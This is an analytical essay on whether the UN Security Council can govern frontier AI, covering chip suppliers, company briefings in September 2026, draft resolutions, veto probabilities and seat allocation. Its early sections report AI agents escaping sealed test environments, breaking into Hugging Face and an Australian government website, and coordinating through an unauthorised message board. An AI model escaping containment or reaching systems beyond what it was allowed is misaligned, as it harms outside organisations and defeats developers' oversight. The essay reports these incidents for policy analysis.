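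Production of advanced AI chips currently depends on the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, so each can hold up the growth of the whole industry. World AI compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to the Stanford figures. If all deliveries of new chips stopped for twelve months, developers would end the year with roughly 30% of the compute they would otherwise have had (1 ÷ 3.3 ≈ 0.30). They would still have their existing machines and models, so a supply cut-off could slow the next generation of models but would not help against a model that was already causing harm.

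These suppliers also lack a regular seat on the Council. South Korea's latest elected term ended in 2025, Japan's in 2024 and the United Arab Emirates' in 2023, and none of the governments in the table held a seat in 2026. The Council could in principle pass a binding resolution on chip exports without a vote from any of the main exporters. UN members outside the Council can ask to join a discussion that affects their interests, but Taiwan cannot do so as a state because the government in Beijing represents China at the UN.

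### Why control of a model lies with a company

Physically, a frontier model is a very large file of numbers, called its *weights*, running on many computers at once. In the United States, the company that holds the file decides who may use the model, which safeguards to switch on and whether to keep it running. It also holds the logs that record what the model did. A government can regulate the company, but it usually has to work through the company's staff to find out anything or change anything. (The developer of an open-weight model gives up much of this control.)

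Two incidents in 2026 show how much this matters for international security. In July, OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of its *agents*, AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents escaped their sealed test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open AI models. Hugging Face's forensic timeline records about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. According to a brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI, recounted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI says it did not establish until 20 July that its agents had probably carried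 it out.

Hugging Face then turned to a Chinese model to help defend itself, because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Council this, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. One company's software had attacked a second company, which defended itself with software from a third, and the developers of the two models were in rival permanent members. In the published accounts, no government directed the attack or the defence.

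In the other case, the victim was a government. On 23 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government website in June and accessed public and non-public files. The Center on International Cooperation describes the target as a health statistics database. *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026), a report on the Hungarian news site 444, adds that OpenAI informed the Australian government months later, in a message to a general email address. That detail needs confirmation from Australia or OpenAI. If it is right, the Australian government relied on a foreign company to tell it about an intrusion into its own files, and on its staff to read the message.

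Anthropic has had a similar problem. Stanciuc reports that the company has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during tests. Stanciuc also reports that OpenAI's agents were also involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, which distributes software packages.

International law normally holds a state responsible for a private company's conduct only if the state directed or controlled that conduct, or later adopted it as its own. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the US government directed OpenAI's agents. If an American intelligence agency had taken the Australian files, Australia would have had a dispute with the United States. Instead, it had a complaint against a company in San Francisco, and American authorities have far more power over that company than Australian authorities do.

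The agents in both cases did things OpenAI had not intended, but OpenAI still controlled them in the sense that it could investigate them, restrict them and turn them off. No permanent member's government, not even the American one, was as well placed to do any of this quickly.

### How a company addresses the Council

Companies speak to the Council under Rule 39 of its provisional rules of procedure, which allows the Council to invite UN officials or "other persons, whom it considers competent for the purpose" to supply information or other assistance. These people, usually called briefers, may speak and sometimes answer questions, but they cannot vote, propose a draft resolution or take part in negotiations over one.

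Inviting a briefer is a procedural decision, so no permanent member can veto it. In practice the member holding the presidency, which rotates monthly, proposes the briefers, and they usually speak without a vote. Which companies brief the Council therefore depends a good deal on which country is presiding. At the Council's first AI meeting, under the British presidency in July 2023, the briefers included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In December 2024, under the American presidency, they included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

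France held the presidency in September 2026 and invited more senior company figures. The day before the meeting, a French official listed four briefers, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, would speak first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Delangue of Hugging Face would then speak, both by video link.

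### What the companies asked for on 23 September 2026

Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems unless they could provide strong evidence that people could keep them safe and under control. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of his requests. He asked for common international standards for measuring frontier models' capabilities and risks, and for a fast system to report and classify AI incidents. He also wanted secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn one another of new weaknesses, which might have spared Australia the wait.

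Amodei's requests came closer to arms control. He began with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed evaluation and verification systems, so that states could assess frontier models for themselves and check whether others were keeping their promises. Last, he proposed common global tests for misuse and loss of control, along with a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents. *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (dpa-AFX, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic "will slow down as much as necessary" to make sure that each release is safe. He added that no single company could manage the risks.

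Delangue wanted more openness than either of them. He asked for mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, so that outsiders could learn from each incident. According to Xinhua, he worried less about powerful AI itself than about its uneven distribution, which could give attackers an edge over defenders and a few companies and countries an edge over the rest. He recommended open-source tools as a remedy and warned against basing policy on fear.

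Delangue's remedy conflicts with at least part of Amodei's programme. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot later withdraw the model or restore safeguards that users remove, which makes a ban on using AI for biological weapons harder to enforce. But if every strong model stays closed, defenders need permission from a few companies, as Hugging Face discovered in July. The companies agreed that someone should collect reports of serious incidents, which was the most practical suggestion the Council heard from them. In the published accounts of their speeches, none of the three asked for a seat or a vote, and Altman said that the most important decisions could not be left to laboratories in San Francisco and should fall to governments accountable to their people.

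Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, all large American developers, did not brief the Council. They did not necessarily refuse, since the presidency chooses whom to invite. That week, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta attended a White House dinner with Presidents Trump and Xi, as did Altman, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Companies can reach a permanent member without a Rule 39 invitation, and probably have more effective ways to do so.

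Chinese companies were also missing. Before the meeting, a source told Reuters that the Council had invited DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese firms to make statements, but that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not plan to attend. The Straits Times published the report as *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say*, and included the source's caution that plans could still change. Zhang (2026) also expected DeepSeek and Moonshot to brief, in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times.

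Apparently neither Chinese chief executive addressed the Council. 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for the state news agency Xinhua, name the same four invited speakers as the French official. Xinhua is very unlikely to have left out a Chinese chief executive who had just addressed the Security Council. The press accounts are strong evidence, but the UN's verbatim record would settle the matter. Their absence was a loss for the Council because, as Reuters observed, the heads of China's leading developers have rarely discussed in public whether AI systems might deceive people or escape human control. The Council heard what two American developers fear from their own models, but nothing directly from the companies whose open-weight models other states are most likely to download.

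### Should companies have a formal place?

The idea of giving companies more than an invitation owes much to *The AI Power Paradox*, a 2023 Foreign Affairs essay by Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk firm Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. They argued that AI developers exercise a kind of sovereignty within the digital systems they build. Because governments cannot regulate those systems effectively from outside, they argued, international institutions should include the companies alongside states. They proposed new institutions for AI, including a scientific body and a board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, but did not call for company seats on the Security Council.

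The International Labour Organization, a UN agency founded in 1919, is a working precedent for non-state votes. Each member state sends four delegates to the annual conference: two from the government, one for employers and one for workers. Each delegate votes individually, and a new labour convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If every delegate votes, governments hold half the votes and cannot pass a convention alone. Employers hold a quarter, which gives business real influence but not a veto, because blocking a convention would take more than another twelfth of the votes (1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12).

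The arrangement would be hard to copy for frontier AI because every country has employers but very few have a frontier developer. If each state had a company delegate, most would have to send one from a firm that only uses AI. If only the leading developers had seats, most seats would go to American companies, adding to the influence of a country that already has a veto. Employers in the labour organisation also face organised workers with an equal number of votes, and it is unclear who would fill the workers' role for AI. Independent scientists, the companies' customers and people at risk from an accident all have a claim to it, but no established organisation represents them together.

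Governments themselves object to company seats on grounds of accountability. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that governments could not "outsource to private companies" their first duty of protecting people, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A company answers mainly to its owners, and a citizen of Peru who disliked how OpenAI voted could not remove its delegate. Supporters of company seats can reply that plenty of governments at the UN never faced a fair election, and that employers' delegates have voted in the International Labour Organization since 1919 without displacing governments. A company vote could therefore be tolerable when states hold a majority, but that is not a reason to give a developer one at the Council, where fifteen votes decide and the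 results can bind the whole UN membership.

A more damaging objection is that the companies were serving their own interests. A former OECD official, writing in IPS Journal, complained that the speakers calling for restraint were chief executives racing to build more powerful systems. She also noted that, apart from member states' representatives, the Council had heard no women and nobody from civil society or the global South. Bengio rejected the companies' claim that competition traps them, and told the Council that they could slow down if they chose. Rules can also favour the companies that help to write them. Strict testing standards cost an established laboratory less, relative to its size, than a newcomer, while openness suits a company such as Hugging Face that hosts open models. The Straits Times reported that Chinese state media dismissed the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to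 preserve American dominance.

Some of this suspicion goes too far. Bengio told the Council that many people thought the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour behind them. OpenAI gained little from the news that its agents had broken into another company. States on the Council are self-interested too, and a permanent member can veto an enforcement measure against itself. But giving OpenAI a vote on the consequences of an OpenAI incident would add another case of this known weakness.

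The best argument for giving companies a formal place is that they know things governments do not. Without OpenAI's logs, for example, nobody could fully reconstruct how its agents got out in July. This is a good reason to make companies testify and hand over records, as Delangue proposed, but neither requires giving them a vote. Rule 39 already provides for testimony, but it gives no power to compel a company to appear or to answer truthfully. That power would have to come from national law, which for the leading developers mostly means American and Chinese law.

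A permanent seat for a company would also become outdated faster than one for a state. Suleyman was running Inflection AI, a start-up trying to compete at the frontier, when his essay with Bremmer appeared in August 2023. Seven months later Microsoft hired him and most of his staff, and Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses.

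## What could the Council do about frontier AI, and would five vetoes stop it?

The Security Council is the only international body that can impose the same legal duty on every UN member at once and that has both frontier AI states, the United States and China, as permanent members. A government could spare its AI companies from a treaty by declining to ratify it, but it could not opt out of a Chapter VII decision once the Council had adopted it.

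The Council has used this power to write general rules on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, but on AI it has mostly held meetings. The United States opposes international control of AI, and its veto would be enough to stop a strong resolution. The vetoes of the three permanent members that don't build frontier models are a smaller obstacle, and Russia's accounts for most of it.

Those who want the Council involved argue that frontier AI is part of its ordinary business. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* said that AI escaping control in ways that affect states' security fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate", and wondered whether interacting algorithms could one day start a war. France argued more narrowly, according to the Center on International Cooperation, that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise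 that has both peaceful and harmful uses. On that view, the Council could act without stretching its mandate, because AI is a new route to dangers the Council already deals with.

### How the Council has made rules for every state

Most Chapter VII resolutions concern a particular country or conflict, but Resolution 1373 named no country and had no end date. The Council adopted it unanimously on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. It declared international terrorism a threat to peace and ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them refuge and bring them to trial. It also created a committee of all fifteen Council members and gave governments 90 days to report to it. By mid-2003 every UN member had sent at least one report.

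Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, applied the same method to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It targets *non-state actors*, meaning people or organisations that act without a state's lawful authority. States may not help them obtain such weapons and must control the relevant materials on their territory. States must also pass and enforce laws against non-state actors making, acquiring or using these weapons, and against assisting or financing an attempt.

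An AI resolution would need to start with a finding under Article 39, for example that misuse of frontier models by non-state actors, or loss of control over such models, threatens international peace. It could then adapt the duties in resolution 1540 one by one.

| Duty in resolution 1540 | Possible counterpart for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Forbid non-state actors to make or acquire the weapons | Make it a crime to build weapons with a model's help, or to train a frontier model in secret |
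| Keep account of sensitive materials | Keep a register of very large training runs |
| Protect the materials physically | Set security standards for model weights |
| Control borders and exports | License exports of weights and advanced chips |
| Report to a committee of the Council | Report national laws and serious incidents |

The precedents also have weaknesses. Resolution 1373 does not define terrorism, and some governments have used it to justify laws against their political opponents. An AI resolution that left "loss of control" or "frontier model" undefined could give them a similar excuse to restrict software they dislike. More than 180 states have sent the 1540 committee a first report, but the committee cannot inspect those states, and neither resolution penalizes states that pass weak laws.

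Some governments also objected that fifteen states were legislating for everyone else. Pakistan, then an elected member, made this complaint about resolution 1540 before voting for it. The United States had pushed for the resolution, and the five permanent members negotiated it for months before the elected members saw a draft. China got wording on intercepting shipments removed.

That history is less encouraging for AI than it first appears. The duties imposed in 2001 and 2004 fell on terrorists and smugglers, whom none of the five wanted to protect, and the United States, the most powerful member, was asking for them. The United States opposes an AI resolution. Most of the duties in one would fall on a few American and Chinese companies that their governments regard as national assets.

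### What the Council has done about AI

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. James Cleverly, then its foreign secretary, said that countries "urgently need to shape the global governance of transformative technologies", according to Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. The United States convened the second meeting in December 2024, and South Korea, then an elected member, held the third in September 2025. The fourth, which France organised in September 2026, was the first to concentrate on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possible loss of human control. The heads of three AI companies spoke at that meeting.

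Council members have also met informally. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists two *Arria-formula meetings*, which members can host without a formal Council decision. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held one on hate speech and disinformation in December 2023, and Greece, France and South Korea held the other on safe and trustworthy AI in April 2025.

On 31 December 2025 four Council members issued a statement on AI, and it committed nobody else. It stressed that any use of AI must comply with international law, including humanitarian and human rights law. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* described the statement's vagueness on governance as useful, because interested members could monitor AI's effects on security without first settling who has jurisdiction.

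The Council had apparently not adopted a resolution devoted to AI by the end of November 2026. The General Assembly has passed more on the subject, though it cannot bind states. By December 2024, when Secretary-General António Guterres addressed the Council's second meeting on AI, the Assembly had passed two resolutions on AI cooperation and was about to consider a third, on military uses, according to Global Issues' *Humanity's fate can't be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* (2024).

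Guterres returned to the Council on 24 November 2026 for a debate on conflict resolution and new technology. He called for common baselines for frontier systems, shared methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and independent oversight that would also cover the companies. But he wanted states to build this cooperation through the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its scientific panel, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. Both are outside the Council and open to all countries.

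### What the five governments said in September 2026

On 23 September 2026 the United States came closest to ruling out a Council role. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue "in this forum and in others cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance" (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). He saw no reason to pause development or create new global structures because of rapid progress. He wanted bodies such as the Council to share best practices and help countries build their own expertise (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

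This objection would apply to almost any international regulator, however its seats were distributed. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces it to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. In the plan, the administration complained that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and are open to Chinese influence. It prefers to set standards in practice by getting other countries to adopt American technology. With that alternative, it has little reason to accept binding rules from a Council where China has a veto.

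China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and said technology giants should submit to legal regulation and public oversight. He also promoted open-source development and attacked American dominance, accusing "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony". China favours a global framework based on consensus, and its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative used similar terms. Consensus would protect China from rules it had not accepted, much as its veto does.

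Russia questioned whether the Council was the right place to discuss AI. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said Western states dominate the Council and might use it to impose a self-interested approach that entrenched their lead. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) reports that he also complained that the Council has too few members from Africa, Asia and Latin America for the global South to be properly heard. He wanted AI-assisted cyberattacks discussed in the UN's permanent forum on cybersecurity, and autonomous weapons in the expert group in Geneva, which had agreed a report by consensus that month. He was open to dialogue among states, provided it was inclusive and consensus-based.

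Repkin had a point about representation, since no African or Latin American state has a permanent seat. His claim of Western dominance was weaker. In 2026 the Western members were the United States, Britain, France, Denmark, Greece and Latvia, which left them three votes short of the nine needed to pass a resolution, and Russia could veto any resolution that got nine. Russia's concern for inclusive forums also serves its own interests, because a forum that works by consensus gives it much the same blocking power as the Council.

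France supported global rules more openly than any other permanent member. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the situation to the start of the atomic age, according to the pan-Arab newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). He said AI capabilities should advance no faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks. 尚 and 谭 report that he urged states to write common rules within the UN framework and create a global governance mechanism.

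Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, asked for rigorous testing of frontier models, more openness from the companies and better defences against incidents. He reminded the Council that its founders had meant it for "the greatest collective challenges of our time", according to the Foreign Office's text of his speech. But his concrete plans were for the G20, where Britain would put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency while working towards a single set of global principles and standards. He also said that Britain's AI Security Institute worked "hand in glove" with the United States. Britain would be reluctant to risk that relationship over a Council draft that Washington opposed.

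None of the five permanent members is reported to have asked for a binding resolution. France and Britain wanted rules, but neither proposed a text for the Council to vote on.

### Five gaps in the Council's working methods

Even if the permanent members agreed to act, the Council would struggle to handle the subject. The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, from New York University, identifies five practical gaps:

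1. The Council has no regular access to technical expertise on AI risks.
2. It does not consistently consider AI when it deals with particular countries.
3. Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI.
4. It has not worked out when AI amounts to a threat to the peace under Article 39.
5. It lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as conflict prevention and monitoring sanctions.

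The fourth gap matters most for frontier AI, because any action under Chapter VII starts with that finding. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 each treated a whole category of danger as a threat. The Council could do the same for frontier AI in one sentence, but it would be difficult to decide which systems that sentence covered.

The third gap was visible in July 2026, when OpenAI took days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. A sanctions resolution has to name a target, and in the first days after such an incident the Council might not know whether a hostile state, a criminal group or a failed test had caused it.

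The first gap would be easier to close. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, briefed the Council in September, and the panel could do so regularly. But the Center does not expect the permanent members to agree on a dedicated AI committee, and recommends adapting existing tools. It also expects resistance from the members that are developing military AI. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, has already objected, telling the Council that existing law was sufficient and that he saw no convincing case for further preventive limits on military AI, according to a TASS report on the news site Mosregtoday.

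The Center sees some value in the debates. When states keep endorsing an idea such as "meaningful human control" in the Council and the Assembly, it can gradually become customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. But states must also act on the idea consistently, which takes time, and a frontier AI model can become obsolete in less time than the Council took to hold its first two meetings on AI.

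### A draft on incident reporting

A draft resolution could require every state to make its AI developers report serious incidents to their government within 72 hours. That government would then have to warn any affected country and inform a Council committee. Under this rule, Australia should have heard within days, not months, that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website. The idea also has support outside governments. Xinhua reports that Bengio asked the Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism.

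The United States would be the most likely to veto it. Most of the reports would concern American companies, and Washington would have to describe weaknesses in their systems to a committee that included China and Russia. A committee with authority over national reporting would also closely resemble the global governance that Kratsios rejected. The administration is willing to exchange some warnings, since it agreed to a separate channel with China for AI incidents that same week. It would more readily accept a voluntary system, or one that let it warn the affected government without telling the Council.

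China would probably accept a duty to notify other states, given Fu's interest in emergency response. It would have more trouble accepting independent experts who could question a government's reports. China and Russia vetoed a panel of this kind, an American-backed group to monitor sanctions on Iran, and the General Assembly met on 1 October 2026 to discuss the veto (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026).

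Russia might veto even a mild version on the ground that cyberattacks belong in another forum. In December 2021 it vetoed a draft that treated climate change as a security risk, after similarly arguing that the subject belonged in specialised bodies. Twelve members, including the United States, voted for the draft, and China abstained. France and Britain would have little reason to oppose incident reporting, because they could expect to receive far more warnings than they sent.

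### A draft on biological weapons

A ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed to the Council, ought to be the easiest of the three. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its member states to develop such weapons, and resolution 1540 requires every state to prohibit non-state actors from doing so. Both texts apply regardless of method, so they already cover the use of an AI model.

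A resolution that repeated the ban would therefore add little, and could still fail. In April 2024 the United States and Japan proposed a resolution affirming the treaty ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Russia vetoed it, despite being a party to the treaty, and China abstained. Biological weapons are also a particularly bitter subject between Russia and the United States. In November 2022 Russia asked the Council to investigate its allegations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and all ten elected members abstained. Russia could bring the same allegations into negotiations on an AI draft.

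To be useful, the draft would need to impose specific duties. It might oblige states to make developers test whether a new model can help with weapons before they release it, and to make synthetic DNA companies screen their orders. The testing rule would be awkward for China, because its leading developers release open-weight models, and users can strip the safeguards from these. A strict rule could stop those developers from publishing their best models while barely affecting American companies that keep their weights private, and China might reasonably suspect that this was its purpose.

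The American position would depend on who did the checking. The United States rejected a proposed system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, partly out of concern for commercial secrets. But in September 2025, President Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. A draft that left testing to national authorities could probably win American support and might avoid a Chinese veto. The United States would be less likely to accept international inspectors in its laboratories.

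### A draft limiting frontier training

The most ambitious draft would restrict the training of frontier models. Stanciuc reports that Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI when he addressed the Council. A resolution could implement this by requiring every state to forbid training runs above a certain amount of compute unless the developer had passed agreed safety tests.

The United States would veto this, given its stated position. The day before the Council met, Trump told the General Assembly that he would not hold back the growth of AI and that the United States intended to keep its lead over China.

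A change of president might soften that position, but the two frontier states would still want different limits. A general pause would preserve the American lead, so China would have good reason to refuse one. The United States would have good reason to refuse a fixed ceiling above today's best model, because Chinese developers could catch up while American developers waited. Each government would also need to know what the other was training, including in military data centres, where neither would welcome inspectors.

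Something similar happened with the atomic bomb, which Barrot used as a comparison. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed international control of atomic energy, with no veto over the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union, which was still working on its own bomb, wanted the American weapons destroyed first and would not give up the veto. Ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan went no further.

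Russia would probably also object to training limits, on the grounds that they keep latecomers out. In November 2026 a committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian resolution opposing the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and corporations. The vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. France might worry about its planned data centres, but a limit designed for the leading American developers would probably be well above anything Mistral trains. These objections would matter little if the United States had already rejected the draft.

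### What three more vetoes might cost

Any binding AI resolution needs both Washington and Beijing to accept it, or at least to abstain. The extra cost of having five vetoes is therefore the chance that France, Britain or Russia blocks something that those two would accept. Suppose that France and Britain would each let such a text through with a probability of 0.95, and Russia with a probability of 0.7. If they decided independently, the chance of the text surviving all three would be:

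0.95 × 0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 0.63

On these figures, the three extra vetoes would stop about 37% of the texts that the United States and China could both accept. The figures are invented, because the Council has never voted on a resolution devoted to AI and there is no record from which to estimate them. Changing them still shows why the extra vetoes would stop so many texts.

| France | United Kingdom | Russia | Chance that none of the three blocks |
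|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Removing the French and British vetoes would raise the chance that no member vetoes only from 0.63 to 0.70, while removing Russia's would raise it to 0.90. The assumed 0.95 chance that France or Britain would each withhold a veto may even be too low, because neither has cast one since 1989.

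The members' decisions to consent are not independent either. France and Britain often vote alike, and both they and Russia would watch what the two frontier states did. Dependence among these three makes little difference to the chance that they all consent. That chance would be 0.70 if their refusals overlapped as much as possible, with France and Britain objecting only to texts that Russia also opposed, and 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 − 0.30 = 0.60 if no two of them ever objected to the same text.

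The link between China and Russia matters more. China cast all its vetoes from 2007 to 2025 together with Russia, so a text that China accepts already leaves out some of what Russia would most dislike. Russia should therefore be more likely to consent to that text than to AI resolutions in general, with a probability perhaps well above 0.7. But Russia also blocks texts that China would let pass. Besides the drafts on climate change and space weapons, it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel on North Korean sanctions in March 2024, while China abstained. In November 2024 it vetoed a draft on protecting civilians in Sudan that all fourteen other members, including China and the United States, supported.

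A simple probability also leaves out bargaining. Russia could let an AI resolution through in return for weaker wording or a concession on something unrelated, such as sanctions. The resolution would then count as a success in the table, even though the extra veto had made it worse.

### Which obstacle is larger?

The disagreement between Washington and Beijing is probably the main obstacle today, and American opposition to global governance is the largest part of it. If the United States and China would both accept twenty of a hundred possible drafts, a figure as invented as the others, eighty would fail before the other three permanent members mattered. At a survival rate of 0.63, those three would stop about seven of the remaining twenty. Their vetoes would stop more drafts than disagreement between the United States and China only if those two could agree on more than about 73 in a hundred.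 Nothing in the speeches of September 2026 suggests they are close to that.

Changing the permanent membership to match AI capability would therefore not get a strict version of any of the three drafts passed. If only the United States and China had vetoes, the Council would still face American opposition to outside control and Chinese suspicion of rules that favour closed models. Britain and France, which lack frontier models, have also been useful as permanent members because they convened two of the Council's four formal meetings on AI, while China has convened none.

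The mismatch could matter more after a disaster. The Council adopted resolution 1373 within three weeks of the September 11 attacks, which made the United States want binding rules urgently. If a frontier model helped to cause an epidemic, Washington and Beijing might agree just as quickly, and Russia's veto could then be the main remaining obstacle. In 2001 Russia had its own reasons to vote yes, because it was describing its war in Chechnya as a campaign against terrorism. In return for supporting an AI resolution, it might want better access to the technology, which its deputy ambassador requested on 23 September.

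## Should seats follow AI capability?

The UN Charter sets no technical test for a permanent seat, so it doesn't support people who complain that the permanent members no longer match the AI powers. Their practical argument is that rules on frontier AI will fail unless the states that build the systems agree to them. This is partly true, but it doesn't justify giving seats to those states alone. International bodies that reserve seats for technically advanced states have also found it hard to keep those seats in line with capability.

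### The argument from the builders' consent

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A rule on frontier AI works only if the frontier states, whose companies build the models, consent to it.
2. Every other state with a veto makes agreement harder without adding any control over the models.
3. Vetoes should therefore go to the frontier states and to nobody else.

A limit on training shows the appeal of tying seats to AI capability. If the United States refused to apply one, the world's largest training runs would continue whatever the other 192 UN members did. A refusal by Kenya would change very little, because nobody there has enough chips for such a run.

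Belgium made a similar claim in 1956, when twelve states were drafting the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency promotes civil nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Belgium was then a principal producer of uranium and wanted guaranteed representation for the producers, "without whom there would be no Agency" (quoted in Mayhew 2026, *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, a history of the agency's Board of Governors). Most of Belgium's uranium came from a mine in the Congo, then its colony, so the rule would have rewarded Belgium for the mine and given the Congolese nothing.

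A state can claim a seat on at least two other grounds: *exposure*, because its people would suffer if something went wrong, and *representation*, because the rules will bind it. The Congolese had both claims, since they lived beside the mine and would be subject to whatever rules the agency made.

### Whose consent does a rule need?

A limit on training needs the frontier states' consent, but other rules need cooperation from many more states. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a ban on using the model to design a virus has to work wherever someone has enough chips to run it. Russia cannot build a frontier model, but it can run a Chinese one, so the ban would be much weaker if Russia ignored it. Kenya's cooperation would matter too if a group set up a laboratory in Nairobi.

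Needing a state's consent is not by itself a reason to give it a seat. Most states accept IAEA inspections by signing an agreement with the agency, and most of those states are not on its Board at any given time. The United States could likewise accept outside testing of its models by treaty, without a seat on the body that runs the tests. The argument for a seat is stronger at the Security Council, whose Chapter VII decisions bind member states even if they have not agreed to them. A frontier AI state without a veto could be bound by a decision it had voted against, and it would probably ignore that decision.

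Supporters of this argument also apply it only to states, although AI companies control the models more directly than any government does. If control earned a seat, OpenAI would have a better claim than the United States. Supporters can answer that Washington can make OpenAI obey a law. This is a good answer, but it bases the claim to a seat on legal authority over the companies, so technical capability alone is not enough.

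### Do the other states only add cost?

Extra vetoes make agreement harder, because France, Britain and above all Russia can block texts that the United States and China would accept. But other countries can still help control AI. Britain can test models, and the states along the chip supply chain can slow the growth of compute. A state harmed by an AI system can also hold evidence that the developer lacks, such as the Australian government's own records of what an OpenAI agent did on a government website. A state can contribute all of this without a veto, so these are reasons to include it in the work and perhaps give it a vote.

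Exposure provides a better reason to let other states restrain the builders. Suppose that a training run would bring the United States $100 billion in benefits but carry an expected loss of $200 billion, spread across the world in proportion to population. Americans are about 4% of the world's people, so their share of the loss would be:

0.04 × $200 billion = $8 billion

The American government would see a net gain of $92 billion and approve the run, although the world would lose $100 billion. These figures are invented, and a real accident might do more harm in the United States than anywhere else. Still, a body made up only of builders will tend to allow too much whenever the benefits stay in the builder's country and other countries bear much of the risk.

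Exposure to harm is nearly useless as a rule for allocating seats. An engineered epidemic could reach every country, so every country would qualify, and nobody can measure in advance which would suffer most.

Representation faces a similar difficulty because Chapter VII decisions bind all UN members, but population gives a rough measure of it. The two frontier states have about 21% of the world's people, and adding Britain, France and Russia raises the figure only to about 25%. When the Council debated AI in September 2025, developing countries repeatedly said they feared being left behind, according to the Stimson Center. The center warned that standards written mainly in the global North might not meet the South's needs or reflect its values.

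Representation can sometimes favor the states that build frontier AI. A limit on the largest training runs would formally bind every state but restrict almost nobody outside the United States and China, which gives those two a strong claim to a say in it. A duty to pass laws against AI-assisted weapons would not give them the same claim, because Kenya would have to legislate just as China would.

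It is less clear that states comply better with rules they helped to write. Most states reported to the Council under resolution 1540 despite complaints about who wrote it. But reporting takes a government little effort, so the resolution is a poor guide to how states would respond to more demanding rules.

### Five states on three grounds

The three grounds give different results for Britain, France, Russia, India and Kenya. The population shares below are approximate.

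| State | Capability | Exposure | Representation |
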